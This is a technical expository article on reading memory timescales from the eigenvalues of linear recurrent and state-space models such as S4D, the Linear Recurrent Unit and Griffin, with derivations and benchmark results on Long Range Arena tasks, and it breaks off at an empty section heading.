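# Reading memory timescales from the eigenvalues of linear recurrent and state-space models

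## How a linear recurrence keeps and loses its past

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries what it has read forward in a fixed-length list of numbers, its state. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, the attention layers keep every earlier item and look back over all of them, so the computation grows with the square of the sequence length. The recurrent network needs less computation because its state never grows, but that state has to hold everything the network has read, and older material fades from it.

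A linear recurrence multiplies the old state by a transition matrix and adds a contribution from the new input, without applying a nonlinear function. State-space models (SSMs) are networks built from such layers, usually derived from a continuous-time system, with nonlinear maps between layers. S4, its simplified version S4D, the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU) and Mamba are examples. If the matrix stays the same from step to step, its eigenvalues determine how fast an input fades from the state, and they can be computed from the weights in seconds. It is harder to establish how far to trust them as a measure of memory, and the algebra already shows where that measure could fail.

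### The recurrence and its kernel

At step $t$ the layer receives an input $x_t$, updates its state $h_t$ and emits an output $y_t$:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t.$$

For a state of $N$ numbers, $A$ is the $N \times N$ transition matrix, $B$ writes the input into the state and $C$ reads the output from it. Start from an empty state and substitute:

$$h_0 = Bx_0, \qquad h_1 = ABx_0 + Bx_1, \qquad h_2 = A^2Bx_0 + ABx_1 + Bx_2.$$

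Every step puts one more factor of $A$ in front of whatever the state already holds. In general,

$$y_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t} C A^k B \, x_{t-k}.$$

The sequence $CA^kB$, called the kernel, gives the weight of an input from $k$ steps ago in the present output. The recurrence is fixed (the papers call it linear time-invariant) because this weight depends only on the lag $k$, not on the position in the sequence or the content of the input. This also makes the layer a convolution, a filter that slides along the sequence, so training can process all positions in parallel.

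### Modes and time constants

High powers of a matrix are hard to picture. Almost every square matrix, however, factors as $A = P\Lambda P^{-1}$, with the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ on the diagonal of $\Lambda$ and the eigenvectors as the columns of $P$. When the factorisation multiplies itself, each inner $P^{-1}P$ cancels, so $A^k = P\Lambda^kP^{-1}$ and the kernel becomes a sum of plain powers:

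$$CA^kB = \sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n \lambda_n^k b_n, \qquad c = CP, \quad b = P^{-1}B.$$

A mode is an eigenvalue together with its direction in the state. Each step multiplies every mode independently by its own $\lambda_n$. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (Orvieto, Smith and colleagues, 2023) uses this change of variables to replace a full matrix with a complex diagonal one without reducing what the layer can express. S4D starts with a diagonal matrix, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries. *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) writes the S4D kernel directly as the sum above.

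A mode with $|\lambda|$ above 1 grows without limit, one at exactly 1 persists, and one below 1 loses the same fraction of its amplitude at every step. Setting $|\lambda|^k = 1/e$, about 37%, and solving for $k$ gives the time constant

$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}.$$

The half-life is $\tau \ln 2$, or $0.693\,\tau$.

| Magnitude of λ | Time constant (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Steps until 1% is left | Share left after 1,000 steps |
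|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 7 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 7 | 44 | below 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 69 | 458 | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 693 | 4,603 | 37% |

When $|\lambda|$ is close to 1, the time constant is roughly $1/(1-|\lambda|)$ steps, so small changes in $|\lambda|$ change it greatly. Raising $|\lambda|$ from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 8 steps, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 900. A histogram of magnitudes with even bins can easily put memories of 100 and 10,000 steps in the same bar, so it helps to convert eigenvalues into steps before comparing them.

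The largest magnitude in the spectrum (the set of eigenvalues) is the spectral radius, and it sets the long-run decay rate, but faster-decaying modes can dominate the kernel at short lags. If one mode has $\lambda = 0.5$ and weight $c_nb_n = 10$, and another has $\lambda = 0.99$ and weight 0.1, the spectral radius suggests a memory of about a hundred steps. But the fast mode supplies most of the kernel up to lag 6. The slow mode overtakes it at lag 7, by which point the kernel has dropped from 10.1 to about 0.17. The layer does have a hundred-step memory, but at only one or two percent of the strength of its response to the current input.

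### Complex eigenvalues

A real matrix can have complex eigenvalues. Orvieto and colleagues give the example of the two-by-two matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which rotates the state by a quarter turn at each step. Its eigenvalues are $\pm i$. Their magnitude is 1, so the state doesn't decay, and it returns to its starting value after four steps.

In general, write $\lambda = re^{i\theta}$, so that $\lambda^k = r^ke^{ik\theta}$. The complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in conjugate pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, and a pair adds to the kernel a term of the form

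$$2\,|c_nb_n|\, r^k\cos(k\theta + \varphi),$$

where $\varphi$ depends on the write and read weights. The magnitude $r$ sets the decay. The phase $\theta$ sets an oscillation with a period of $2\pi/\theta$ steps. A negative real eigenvalue is the extreme case $\theta = \pi$, in which the mode changes sign at every step.

With $r = 0.99$, $\theta = \pi/50$ and $\varphi = 0$, both the period and the time constant are about 100 steps. An input from 25 steps ago contributes nothing to the output through this pair, and one from 50 steps ago enters with its sign reversed, at 61% of its original strength. A single slow pair therefore retains the last hundred steps unevenly, and a layer needs several frequencies to distinguish one lag from another. Gu and colleagues tested the effect of the starting frequencies in S4D, using CIFAR-10 images read pixel by pixel. Multiplying all the frequencies by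 100, or by 0.01, lowered accuracy by between seven and eight points from a baseline of 85%, even though the starting decay rates, and therefore the time constants, were unchanged.

### From continuous time to steps

Most SSMs start from a differential equation, which for a single mode is $h'(t) = a\,h(t) + b\,x(t)$. Left without input, the mode follows $e^{at}$, and it decays if the real part of $a$ is negative. To run the equation on tokens or pixels, the designer has to choose a step size $\Delta$, the length of continuous time that one item stands for. Zero-order hold, a standard rule, treats the input as constant during each step, and exact integration then gives

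$$h_t = e^{\Delta a}h_{t-1} + \frac{e^{\Delta a}-1}{a}\,b\,x_t.$$

The continuous eigenvalue $a$ becomes the discrete eigenvalue $\lambda = \exp(\Delta a)$. Its magnitude is $\exp(\Delta\,\mathrm{Re}\,a)$, its phase is $\Delta\,\mathrm{Im}\,a$, and its time constant is $-1/(\Delta\,\mathrm{Re}\,a)$.

S4D usually initializes its eigenvalues with a real part of −1/2, which makes the time constant $2/\Delta$ steps. Each channel has its own $\Delta$, drawn log-uniformly between 0.001 and 0.1. The magnitude of the discrete eigenvalue is 0.9995 and the time constant is 2,000 steps at $\Delta = 0.001$, compared with 0.951 and 20 steps at $\Delta = 0.1$. Half the channels should start with time constants below 200 steps. In the variant S4D-Lin, the imaginary parts are $\pi n$ for $n = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, so mode $n$ completes exactly $n$ oscillations within one time constant for any $\Delta$, and changing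 $\Delta$ stretches or compresses the whole kernel in time without changing its shape.

Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2022) interpret $\Delta$ the same way in *How to Train Your HiPPO*. They observe that the standard discretisation rules use only the products $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$, so $\Delta$ simply scales the system, even when the data, such as words, never came from a continuous signal. They give the range of dependencies as $1/\Delta$, or 10 to 1,000 steps, which is half the time constants given above. The figures differ because theirs is the average lag when the past is weighted by $e^{-t}$, while the amplitude of an S4D mode follows $e^{-t/2}$ and takes twice as long to fall to 37%.

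A common rule sets $\Delta$ in proportion to $1/L$ for sequences of length $L$. *Autocorrelation Matters* (2024) calls the assumptions behind this rule restrictive, since a designer seldom knows in advance the timescale on which the data vary. A wrong guess reduces accuracy, at least for systems with a single timescale. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) tests HiPPO systems, linear recurrences whose state holds the coefficients of a polynomial summary of the past, on a signal that mixes many timescales. Systems with horizons from 10 to 10,000 each gave accurate summaries only near their own horizon. Spreading $\Delta$ over two orders of magnitude, as S4D does, hedges against a wrong guess.

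The formula $\exp(\Delta a)$ applies to zero-order hold. The base version of S4D instead uses the bilinear rule, $\lambda = (1+\Delta a/2)/(1-\Delta a/2)$. The two rules agree closely for slowly oscillating modes. At $a = -1/2$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, for example, both give 0.951. They differ for fast oscillations combined with large steps. In S4D-Lin with a state size of 64, the fastest mode has an imaginary part of $31\pi$. At $\Delta = 0.1$, the bilinear rule gives this mode a magnitude of 0.998 and so a time constant of about 490 steps, compared with 20 under zero-order hold. Gu and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between the rules, but assuming the wrong one when computing memory lengths from the continuous parameters can lead to large errors.

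### Where the reading comes from

Linear systems theory commonly uses eigenvalues to measure memory. Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues (2025) write in *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* that eigenvalues near zero cause rapid forgetting and those near the unit circle preserve the signal. The formula for the time constant is also used outside engineering. *Data-driven Reduction of Transfer Operators for Particle Clustering Dynamics* (2026), a study of particles that form clusters, computes the relaxation times of a Markov chain as minus the time between observations divided by the logarithm of an eigenvalue, and presents this as textbook material.

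In neural networks, the idea arose from a training problem. A recurrent network learns by tracing an error at one step back to the earlier steps that caused it, which by the chain rule involves a product of matrices, one per step. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyse how this product can vanish or explode, two problems that Bengio and colleagues had described in 1994. In the linear case, the product over $k$ steps is $A^k$. If the largest eigenvalue is below 1 in magnitude, the contribution of distant steps vanishes exponentially. It can explode only if the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1 in magnitude. The same matrix carries inputs forward and the error signal back, so a layer that has lost an input after a hundred steps also gets almost no error signal from which to learn to keep it.

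*Recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that gradients can explode as memory lengthens even when the eigenvalues stay just inside the unit circle. A small change to a weight acts at every step, and a long memory accumulates the effects. For a single mode with a constant input of 1, the sensitivity of the state to $\lambda$ approaches $1/(1-\lambda)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\lambda = 0.99$ and a million at 0.999. This sensitivity makes slow modes hard to train, so a trained spectrum reflects what the optimiser could reach as well as what the task needed.

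### Three assumptions

The step from a spectrum to a memory length rests first on a constant transition matrix. If the matrix changes, what links past and present is a product of different matrices, the cumulative decay, and the eigenvalues of the separate factors may reveal nothing about it. Consider

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

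All the eigenvalues of $M_1$ and $M_2$ are zero, so applying either matrix repeatedly erases the state within two steps. Yet $M_1M_2$ has an eigenvalue of 4, and a layer that alternates between the two matrices can double its state at every step. Rickenbach and colleagues acknowledge the general problem but note that when the matrices share their eigenvectors, as diagonal matrices do, the eigenvalues multiply mode by mode and the product for each mode gives its decay.

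Mamba falls under that exception because each token sets its own $\Delta$. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) interprets the eigenvalues of Mamba's $\exp(A)$ as memory retention ability. Because $\exp(A)$ is the transition matrix only when $\Delta$ equals 1, the paper also considers the varying $\Delta$. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with recordings of brain activity. *Inferring Multi-Timescale Neural Dynamics with Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) derives its timescales with the matrix held fixed and distinguishes them from the correlations of a process that switches between matrices.

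The modes must also not interact. Diagonalising makes them evolve independently, but if the eigenvectors are far from orthogonal (a non-normal matrix), large contributions to the state can cancel at first and stop cancelling later, so the state grows before it decays. Pascanu and colleagues' proof for nonlinear networks does not account for this. It bounds the norm of the weight matrix by its largest eigenvalue, which is valid when the eigenvectors are orthogonal but can fail otherwise.

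Lastly, an eigenvalue matters only if the layer uses its mode. Each $\lambda_n^k$ enters the kernel multiplied by $c_nb_n$, so if the write weight $b_n$ or the readout weight $c_n$ is zero, the mode has no effect on the output, even if its eigenvalue is 0.9999. Even a mode that the layer uses fully may hold less than its time constant suggests. With $\lambda = 1$ and a write weight of 1, the state is the running sum of all inputs, so the individual inputs can't be recovered from it even though nothing decays.

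### Three tests of memory

*Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) consists of six classification tasks on sequences of 1,000 to 16,000 items, including nested arithmetic, text read byte by byte and images read pixel by pixel. In the longest task, Path-X, the model reads a 128-by-128 image as a sequence of 16,384 pixels and decides whether a dashed path connects two marked points. None of the models tested in 2020 learned anything on this task.

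In multi-query associative recall (MQAR), a model reads a sequence of key-value pairs and must then recall the values of several keys. For example, after A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, the correct answers to the queries A, C, F, E, B are 4, 6, 1, 2, 3. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced the task in *Zoology* (2023) because several attention-free models solved the earlier single-query version perfectly but still did worse than attention at recalling phrases from earlier in real text.

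Mohtashami and Jaggi (2023) tested passkey retrieval in *Random-Access Infinite Context Length for Transformers* by hiding a random number between 1 and 50,000 at a random place in repetitive filler text and asking the model for it at the end. Lengthening the filler shows how much text a model can read and still recall that one number.

The need for slow decay is clearest on Path-X, where a mode with $|\lambda| = 0.999$ retains less than a ten-millionth of its amplitude across 16,384 steps. In their HiPPO paper, Gu and colleagues lowered the initial $\Delta$ for this task until the longest $1/\Delta$ was 10,000 steps, and S4 reached 96% accuracy. When the minimum $\Delta$ was too small, the model could still solve the task, but not consistently.

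Decay is a less likely cause of failure on MQAR. *Memory by Design* (2026) uses training sequences of 64 to 256 tokens with 4 to 64 pairs, and the same mode loses less than a quarter of its amplitude over 256 steps. The state's capacity and the selection of what to store are more plausible limits. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, two-layer models that combine convolutions with gating exceeded 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length, whereas attention succeeded at every length with a width of 64.

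Passkey retrieval requires a model to remember one number across a long stretch of filler text, so it tests how long a model retains information more than how much it can store. *TransformerFAM* (2024) calls it a good smoke test but notes that it does not check whether a model can compress large amounts of information. In *Screening Is Enough* (2026), two versions of an architecture called Multiscreen, with 286 million and 1.3 billion parameters, found the number at every length and position tried. Failures are more useful for studying a recurrence with known decay rates, because the filler length at which the model loses the number can be compared with the layer's time constants.

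## The Linear Recurrent Unit: setting the eigenvalues by hand

By early 2023, S4 and its variants far outperformed transformers on Long Range Arena, and researchers credited much of this to initial matrices derived from HiPPO theory. Orvieto and colleagues tested whether a plain recurrent network could match these models. They kept S4's architecture of six layers with nonlinear maps in between, replaced each state-space layer with an ordinary recurrent one, and changed that layer step by step until the scores matched. The resulting layer, the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU), is not derived from a differential equation and has no step size. Its eigenvalues are parameters that the designer sets directly, which makes it useful for studying how time constants affect a model.

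### From a dense matrix to explicit eigenvalues

The first step towards the Linear Recurrent Unit was to remove the nonlinearity from the recurrence. On sCIFAR, which presents colour CIFAR-10 images as sequences of 1,024 pixels, this raised accuracy from 69.9% with tanh to 72.2% without it. On Pathfinder, the 1,024-pixel version of Path-X, neither network did better than chance.

The transition matrix of this linear network started with independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/N$, the standard Glorot initialisation. For large $N$, the eigenvalues of such a matrix spread uniformly over the unit disk, a result known as the circular law. A circle of radius $r$ encloses a share $r^2$ of the disk, so half the modes start with a magnitude below 0.71 and a time constant under three steps. Only 2% start above 0.99, which is about eight modes with a time constant of 100 steps or more in a state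 of 384 numbers, the size of the LRU on sCIFAR.

Orvieto and colleagues then switched to a complex diagonal matrix and sampled its entries uniformly from the same disk. The new network could express the same functions and began with the same distribution of time constants, yet it scored 86.5% on sCIFAR, the largest gain of the ablation on that task. The starting spectrum therefore can't explain the gain.

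*Recurrent neural networks* offers an explanation based on training. Every entry of a dense matrix influences all the eigenvalues, so the extreme sensitivity of slow modes spreads over all the entries, whereas in a diagonal matrix it stays within a few parameters. Adam, the usual training algorithm, adapts its step size for each parameter separately, so it can take small steps on those few and larger steps on the rest. When networks were trained to imitate random linear systems with eigenvalue magnitudes near 0.99, the LRU did much better than a dense linear network with ten times as many parameters. Making the dense matrix block-diagonal removed most of the difference, and four-by-four blocks were enough.

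The first diagonal model stored each eigenvalue as a real and an imaginary part. To change a mode's frequency without changing its decay, the optimiser had to adjust both numbers together. Orvieto and colleagues instead wrote each eigenvalue as $\lambda = \exp(-s + i\theta)$, where $s$ alone sets the magnitude and $\theta$ alone the phase. Accuracy on sCIFAR fell by about a point, but accuracy on Pathfinder rose above chance for the first time, to 65.4%, with a standard error of nine points over three runs.

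In this form $s$ can still turn negative during training, which pushes $|\lambda|$ above 1 and makes the state explode. The stable version writes $s$ as an exponential too:

$$\lambda = \exp(-e^{\nu} + i\theta).$$

The magnitude now stays below 1 for any value of $\nu$, and Pathfinder accuracy rose to 93.5%. Since $\ln|\lambda| = -e^{\nu}$, the time constant is exactly $e^{-\nu}$ steps, so $\nu$ is the negative logarithm of the time constant. Lowering $\nu$ by 0.69 doubles the time constant, whether from 10 steps to 20 or from 5,000 to 10,000, although $|\lambda|$ hardly changes in the second case.

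| Linear recurrent layer, each row adding one change | sCIFAR | ListOps (nested arithmetic) | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense matrix | 72.2% | 50.4% | chance |
| Complex diagonal matrix | 86.5% | 58.8% | chance |
| Exponential form | 85.4% | 60.5% | 65.4% |
| Enforced stability | 87.2% | 59.4% | 93.5% |
| Ring initialisation | 88.1% | 59.4% | 94.4% |
| Normalised state (the full LRU) | 89.0% | 60.2% | 95.1% |

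### Choosing the ring

Ring initialisation sets the starting time constants by hand. The designer picks two radii, $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and samples the eigenvalues uniformly from the ring between them. Because area grows with the square of the radius, the squared magnitude is what has to be uniform:

$$|\lambda|^2 = r_{\min}^2 + u\,(r_{\max}^2 - r_{\min}^2), \qquad \theta = 2\pi u',$$

with $u$ and $u'$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Radii of 0 and 1 give back the full disk. For sCIFAR, the best radii before normalisation were 0.9 and 0.99, which put every time constant between 9.5 and 99.5 steps, with a median of 18.

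This added 0.9 points on both sCIFAR and Pathfinder. Starting with longer memories helped, but much less than the changes that made the eigenvalues easier to train.

The best initial radii also followed the length of the sequence only loosely. For the Text task, which uses film reviews of up to 4,096 characters, Orvieto and colleagues chose radii between 0.5 and 0.9 for the full LRU. No mode started with a time constant above 9.5 characters, hundreds of times shorter than the longest reviews, yet the model scored 89.4%, against 86.8% for S4. Six stacked layers reach further than one, and training may also have moved the eigenvalues, an effect that the S4D experiments with frozen eigenvalues test.

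### Why the state grows near the unit circle

Moving the ring outwards had a side effect: the training loss at initialisation began to blow up. A single mode is enough to show why. Let $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t$, where the inputs are white noise, meaning independent values with mean 0 and variance 1. Unrolling the recurrence gives $h_t = \sum_k \lambda^k x_{t-k}$. In the expected squared magnitude, every product of two different inputs averages to zero, which leaves

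$$\mathbb{E}|h_t|^2 = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} |\lambda|^{2k} = \frac{1}{1-|\lambda|^2}.$$

At $|\lambda| = 0.99$ this is about 50, so the state is typically seven times as large as one input. At 0.999 it is about 500. Close to the unit circle the value is roughly half the time constant, since a mode that forgets slowly is still adding up inputs from long ago. For a whole ring, Orvieto and colleagues derive

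$$\frac{1}{r_{\max}^2 - r_{\min}^2}\,\ln\frac{1-r_{\min}^2}{1-r_{\max}^2}$$

as the growth of the squared state. With radii of 0.999 and 0.9999, which they used for Path-X, it comes to about 1,280.

The Linear Recurrent Unit normalises each mode by scaling its input by a factor $\gamma$, which starts at $\sqrt{1-|\lambda|^2}$ and then trains as a free parameter. This multiplies the squared state by $\gamma^2$, so its expected value starts at 1 in every mode. On sCIFAR with stability enforced but no normalisation, raising $r_{\max}$ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points. With $\gamma$, accuracy no longer fell, but it barely rose either, although the longest time constants were ten times as long.

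The scaling does not change the relative contributions of different inputs to the state. At $|\lambda| = 0.99$, the newest input supplies 2% of a mode's expected squared magnitude, and at 0.9999 it supplies only 0.02%. The slower mode retains each input for longer but mixes it with far more of the others.

The correction is also exact only for white noise. *Recurrent neural networks* gives the general formula, which shows that correlations between successive inputs make the state grow more. If the correlation falls by 10% with each step, a real mode with eigenvalue 0.99 still has about 17 times the intended squared magnitude after normalisation. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so image models are likely to start with larger states than $\gamma$ allows for.

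### Path-X: enough reach, wrong phases

Of the networks in the table, only the full LRU could learn Path-X, and it needed one more change. The LRU's ring for this task gives time constants between about 1,000 and 10,000 steps. The slowest modes still have 19% of their amplitude after all 16,384 pixels, so decay alone no longer prevented learning.

Without normalisation, the loss started high and training soon settled at a poor solution, with chance accuracy on both training and test images. With $\gamma$ added, the network began to fit the training images, but test accuracy stayed at chance. Orvieto and colleagues then drew the starting phases from $[0, \pi/10]$ instead of the full circle, and test accuracy reached 94.2%. Narrowing the phase range without $\gamma$ also failed.

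They argue that phases from the full circle bias the network towards spurious local patterns. A typical phase on the full circle is a quarter turn, so the period is four steps. A mode with that phase and a time constant of 10,000 steps oscillates 2,500 times before it falls to 37%. Shifting a dash by two pixels reverses its contribution to the mode. The network can use such fine patterns to distinguish the training images, but they don't show whether a path connects two points. With phases up to $\pi/10$, every period is at least 20 steps. This explanation fits the failure on test images well, but the experiment shows only that the phase range mattered.

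The phases of slow modes are hard to correct by training, because an error in $\theta$ accumulates at every step. At a lag of 10,000 steps, an error of 0.0003 radians grows to about half a turn. *Recurrent neural networks* shows that the sensitivity of the state to the phase explodes as $|\lambda|$ approaches 1, and that the LRU's normalisation and exponential form do not solve this problem.

Setting every phase to zero would make the eigenvalues real and rule out oscillation, and *Complex-Valued Phase-Coherent Transformer* (2026) points out that S4D fails on Path-X when its eigenvalues are real. Some frequencies evidently matter more than others. In *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models*, Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) observed that a pixel and the one directly below it lie 128 steps apart in a Path-X sequence, so the data have a strong component with a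 period of 128. The kernels their models learned have peaks at multiples of 128.

S4D-Lin, the variant with evenly spaced frequencies, originally failed on Path-X. It reached 96.0% after Solozabal and colleagues raised the upper end of its range of step sizes from 0.01 to 0.1, so that its first oscillating mode could match the row period. The model already had modes with time constants of up to 20,000 steps. The added step sizes gave it much shorter ones, of 20 to 200 steps, at a useful frequency.

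This affects what we can infer about memory length from the LRU result. A network has to link each pixel to the row below, which is 128 steps later. Over that distance, a mode at $|\lambda| = 0.9$ retains about a millionth of its amplitude, compared with 28% at 0.99. In practice, the network therefore needed a time constant far longer than that of a typical mode on the full disk. It is less clear that it needed one of thousands of steps, because several layers could pass information down the image a few rows at a time. Solozabal and colleagues conclude that models can solve even the hardest tasks in the benchmark with a reach much shorter than the input. Their most direct evidence comes from sCIFAR, where a model retrained with kernels only 32 steps long kept its accuracy. They don't report truncating the kernels for Path-X.

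Solozabal and colleagues' initialisation spaces the phases evenly over the whole frequency range, rather than restricting them to a narrow one, and reaches 94.2% on Path-X, the same as the LRU. This may work because the model has more modes. Of 256 random phases on the full circle, only about four have a period of 128 steps or longer. Restricting the phases to $[0, \pi/10]$ raises this to about 40, while the evenly spaced model has enough modes in each layer for hundreds to have periods that long. It also starts with a much wider spread of decay rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the phases.

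In S4D, the step size implicitly sets the range of initial phases. At $\Delta = 0.001$ with 128 modes, the phases of S4D-Lin start between 0 and $\pi/8$, close to the range that Orvieto and colleagues had to set by hand. So when Gu and colleagues lowered $\Delta$ to solve Path-X with S4, they narrowed the phases as well as lengthening the time constants, and their success doesn't show that longer memory alone made the difference.

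### What later models kept

The LRU weakened the case for HiPPO theory as the source of S4's success. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) attributes stable long-range learning to linearity and a controlled spectrum, and credits the state-space derivation only with supplying a principled starting point. Researchers still use the LRU layer. *Linear Recurrent Unit with Semantic Modulation for Image Super-Resolution* (2026) keeps the exponential form and recommends a smaller interval of phases for very long-range tasks.

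Its best-known descendant is the gated layer that De, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Griffin*, built into language models of up to 14 billion parameters. Each channel has a learned number $a$ between 0 and 1, and each token produces a gate $r_t$, also between 0 and 1. The state then follows

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-a_t^2}\,(i_t x_t), \qquad a_t = a^{8r_t},$$

where $i_t$ is a second gate, on the input. The square root is the LRU's normalisation, recomputed for every token. The starting values come from the LRU as well, since $a^8$ begins uniformly distributed between 0.9 and 0.999. De and colleagues dropped the phases because complex eigenvalues brought no benefit in language modelling.

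That choice may lower accuracy on other data. *State Space Models as Foundation Models* (2024) lists this gated layer at 69.5% on Path-X, far below the LRU. On the five shorter tasks of Long Range Arena, *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) reports an average of 84.7% for the LRU and between 66% and 74% for three gated models, including Mamba. These models differ in gating, eigenvalue type and training set-up, so the scores don't show which difference causes the gap.

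The gate also makes a channel's time constant depend on the tokens. The learned number $a$ sets only the shortest time constant, which occurs when the gate is fully open. If $a^8 = 0.99$, this minimum is 99.5 steps, but a gate of 0.1 gives 995 steps, and a gate near 0 preserves the state almost unchanged.

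## S4D with frozen eigenvalues: does training shape the spectrum?

Orvieto and colleagues chose the LRU's starting time constants by hand. If training leaves the eigenvalues roughly where they began, the trained spectrum reflects the designer's choice, and we can learn little from it about how much memory the task needs. Guan, Kubota and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Determines Learning Direction*, tested this on S4D by training some models normally and others with their eigenvalues frozen at the starting values. They compared spectra using the memory function, which describes all the modes together.

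### The memory function and its limit

Feed a layer independent random inputs with mean zero, and try to reconstruct the input from $k$ steps ago as a weighted sum of the numbers in the present state. The memory function is the share of the input's variance that the best weights $w$ recover:

$$M(k) = 1 - \frac{\min_w \mathbb{E}\left[(w^\top h_t - x_{t-k})^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}[x_{t-k}^2]}.$$

It is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if the state carries no linear trace of that input.

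For a fixed recurrence with distinct eigenvalues, the memory function follows from the spectrum alone. Collect the decay factors at lag $k$ in a vector $v_k = (\lambda_1^k, \dots, \lambda_N^k)^\top$. Then

$$M(k) = v_k^\top S^{-1} v_k, \qquad S = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} v_j v_j^\top.$$

The vector $v_k$ gives how strongly the input from $k$ steps ago persists in each mode, and $S^{-1}$ corrects for the other inputs mixed into the same modes. The write weights don't affect the memory function, because the readout can undo any rescaling of a mode as long as its write weight isn't zero. The eigenvectors don't affect it either, for the same reason, so S4 and S4D have the same memory function if they share their eigenvalues.

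For a single real mode, the formula reduces to $M(k) = (1-\lambda^2)\lambda^{2k}$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the state retains 75% of the newest input's variance and less than a millionth of the variance of the input ten steps back. At $\lambda = 0.99$, it retains 2% of the newest input's variance and 1.6% of the variance of the input ten steps back. Both memory functions sum to 1 over all lags.

The same happens with more modes. Since each $M(k)$ is a single number, it equals the trace of $S^{-1}v_kv_k^\top$, and

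$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} M(k) = \mathrm{tr}\Big(S^{-1}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} v_kv_k^\top\Big) = \mathrm{tr}(I) = N.$$

*Memory of recurrent networks* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2023) gives this proof for distinct, non-zero eigenvalues. *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks* (2020) shows that in general the total equals the rank of the matrix with columns $B, AB, A^2B, \dots$, so it can never exceed the state size. At that limit, remembering more inputs lowers the average accuracy. A state of 32 numbers can reproduce 32 inputs perfectly, as a delay line does by shifting each input along one place per step, or 320 inputs with an average $M$ of 0.1.

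Simulations often disagree with this result. Guan and colleagues themselves measured different totals for their five spectra, all with $N = 32$, where the theory allows only one value. Ballarin and colleagues attribute such gaps to numerical error. When modes overlap heavily, $S$ is hard to invert, and small errors can dominate the result. *Autocorrelation Matters* analyzes a closely related matrix, whose condition number limits how much inversion can magnify an error. For continuous-time modes with real decay rates 1, 2, 3 and so on, this number grows exponentially with the number of modes. For S4D-Lin, whose frequencies are well separated, it stays below about 7 for any state size.

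A trained network also computes with limited precision. S4D-Lin and the related S4D-Inv, which did best in Guan and colleagues' measurements, may therefore have more usable memory than the other spectra, even though all the spectra have the same capacity in exact arithmetic.

### Five spectra on six tasks

S4D-Inv and S4D-Lin both approximate the eigenvalues of a HiPPO matrix. Both set every real part to −1/2, but they space the frequencies differently. Guan and colleagues compared them with three simpler sets: random eigenvalues, evenly spaced real ones, and complex pairs with evenly spaced magnitudes. They trained S4D on all six Long Range Arena tasks with each set, with the eigenvalues either trainable or frozen, using six random seeds per setting. All other hyperparameters came from earlier S4 work. The table gives the best of the six runs for two of the five sets.

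| Task | S4D-Inv, trained | S4D-Inv, frozen | Evenly spaced real, trained | Evenly spaced real, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 59.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 53.0% |
| Text | 85.3% | 85.7% | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| Retrieval | 86.3% | 90.6% | 89.9% | 89.4% |
| Image | 86.4% | 87.3% | 78.2% | 68.6% |
| Pathfinder | 91.0% | 89.9% | 79.7% | 76.9% |
| Path-X | 92.2% | 93.2% | 82.0% | 66.9% |

With S4D-Inv, freezing the eigenvalues lowered accuracy by at most about a point and often raised it. Guan and colleagues report that the frozen HiPPO spectra did better on five tasks. That is true of the worst runs, but in the best runs they did better on only four. The large difference on Retrieval coincides with unstable training when the eigenvalues are trainable. Those six runs ended between 76.0% and 86.3%, while the frozen runs all ended between 90.1% and 90.6%. Freezing removes about a tenth of the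 trainable parameters, and Guan and colleagues attribute the gains partly to less overfitting.

By contrast, training the evenly spaced real eigenvalues improved the best run on every task, by 15 points on Path-X. The trained version was still 11 points behind a frozen S4D-Inv on that task, and its worst run was at chance.

The frozen runs also measure what a task requires of the spectrum more directly than any trained spectrum does, because they show how much accuracy changes when a different set of eigenvalues replaces the usual one. On Retrieval, the best frozen runs for the five sets were within about a point of each other, so this task hardly constrains the spectrum. The spread was 19 points on Image and 26 on Path-X.

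Decay rates can't explain all of that spread. The frozen complex pairs and the real eigenvalues both have evenly spaced magnitudes, but on Path-X the best run with the complex pairs reached 81.3%, compared with 66.9% for the best run with the real eigenvalues. This suggests that frequencies matter here, as they did for the LRU, although the worst run with each set was at chance.

S4D-Lin reached 92.6% on Path-X with trainable eigenvalues and 93.3% with frozen ones, using step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.01. This conflicts with the account of Path-X in the LRU section. Solozabal and colleagues raised the upper limit on step size to 0.1 to make S4D-Lin learn the task, but the 0.01 limit alone can't have caused the earlier failure if S4D-Lin also learned the task under it.

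### How far the eigenvalues moved

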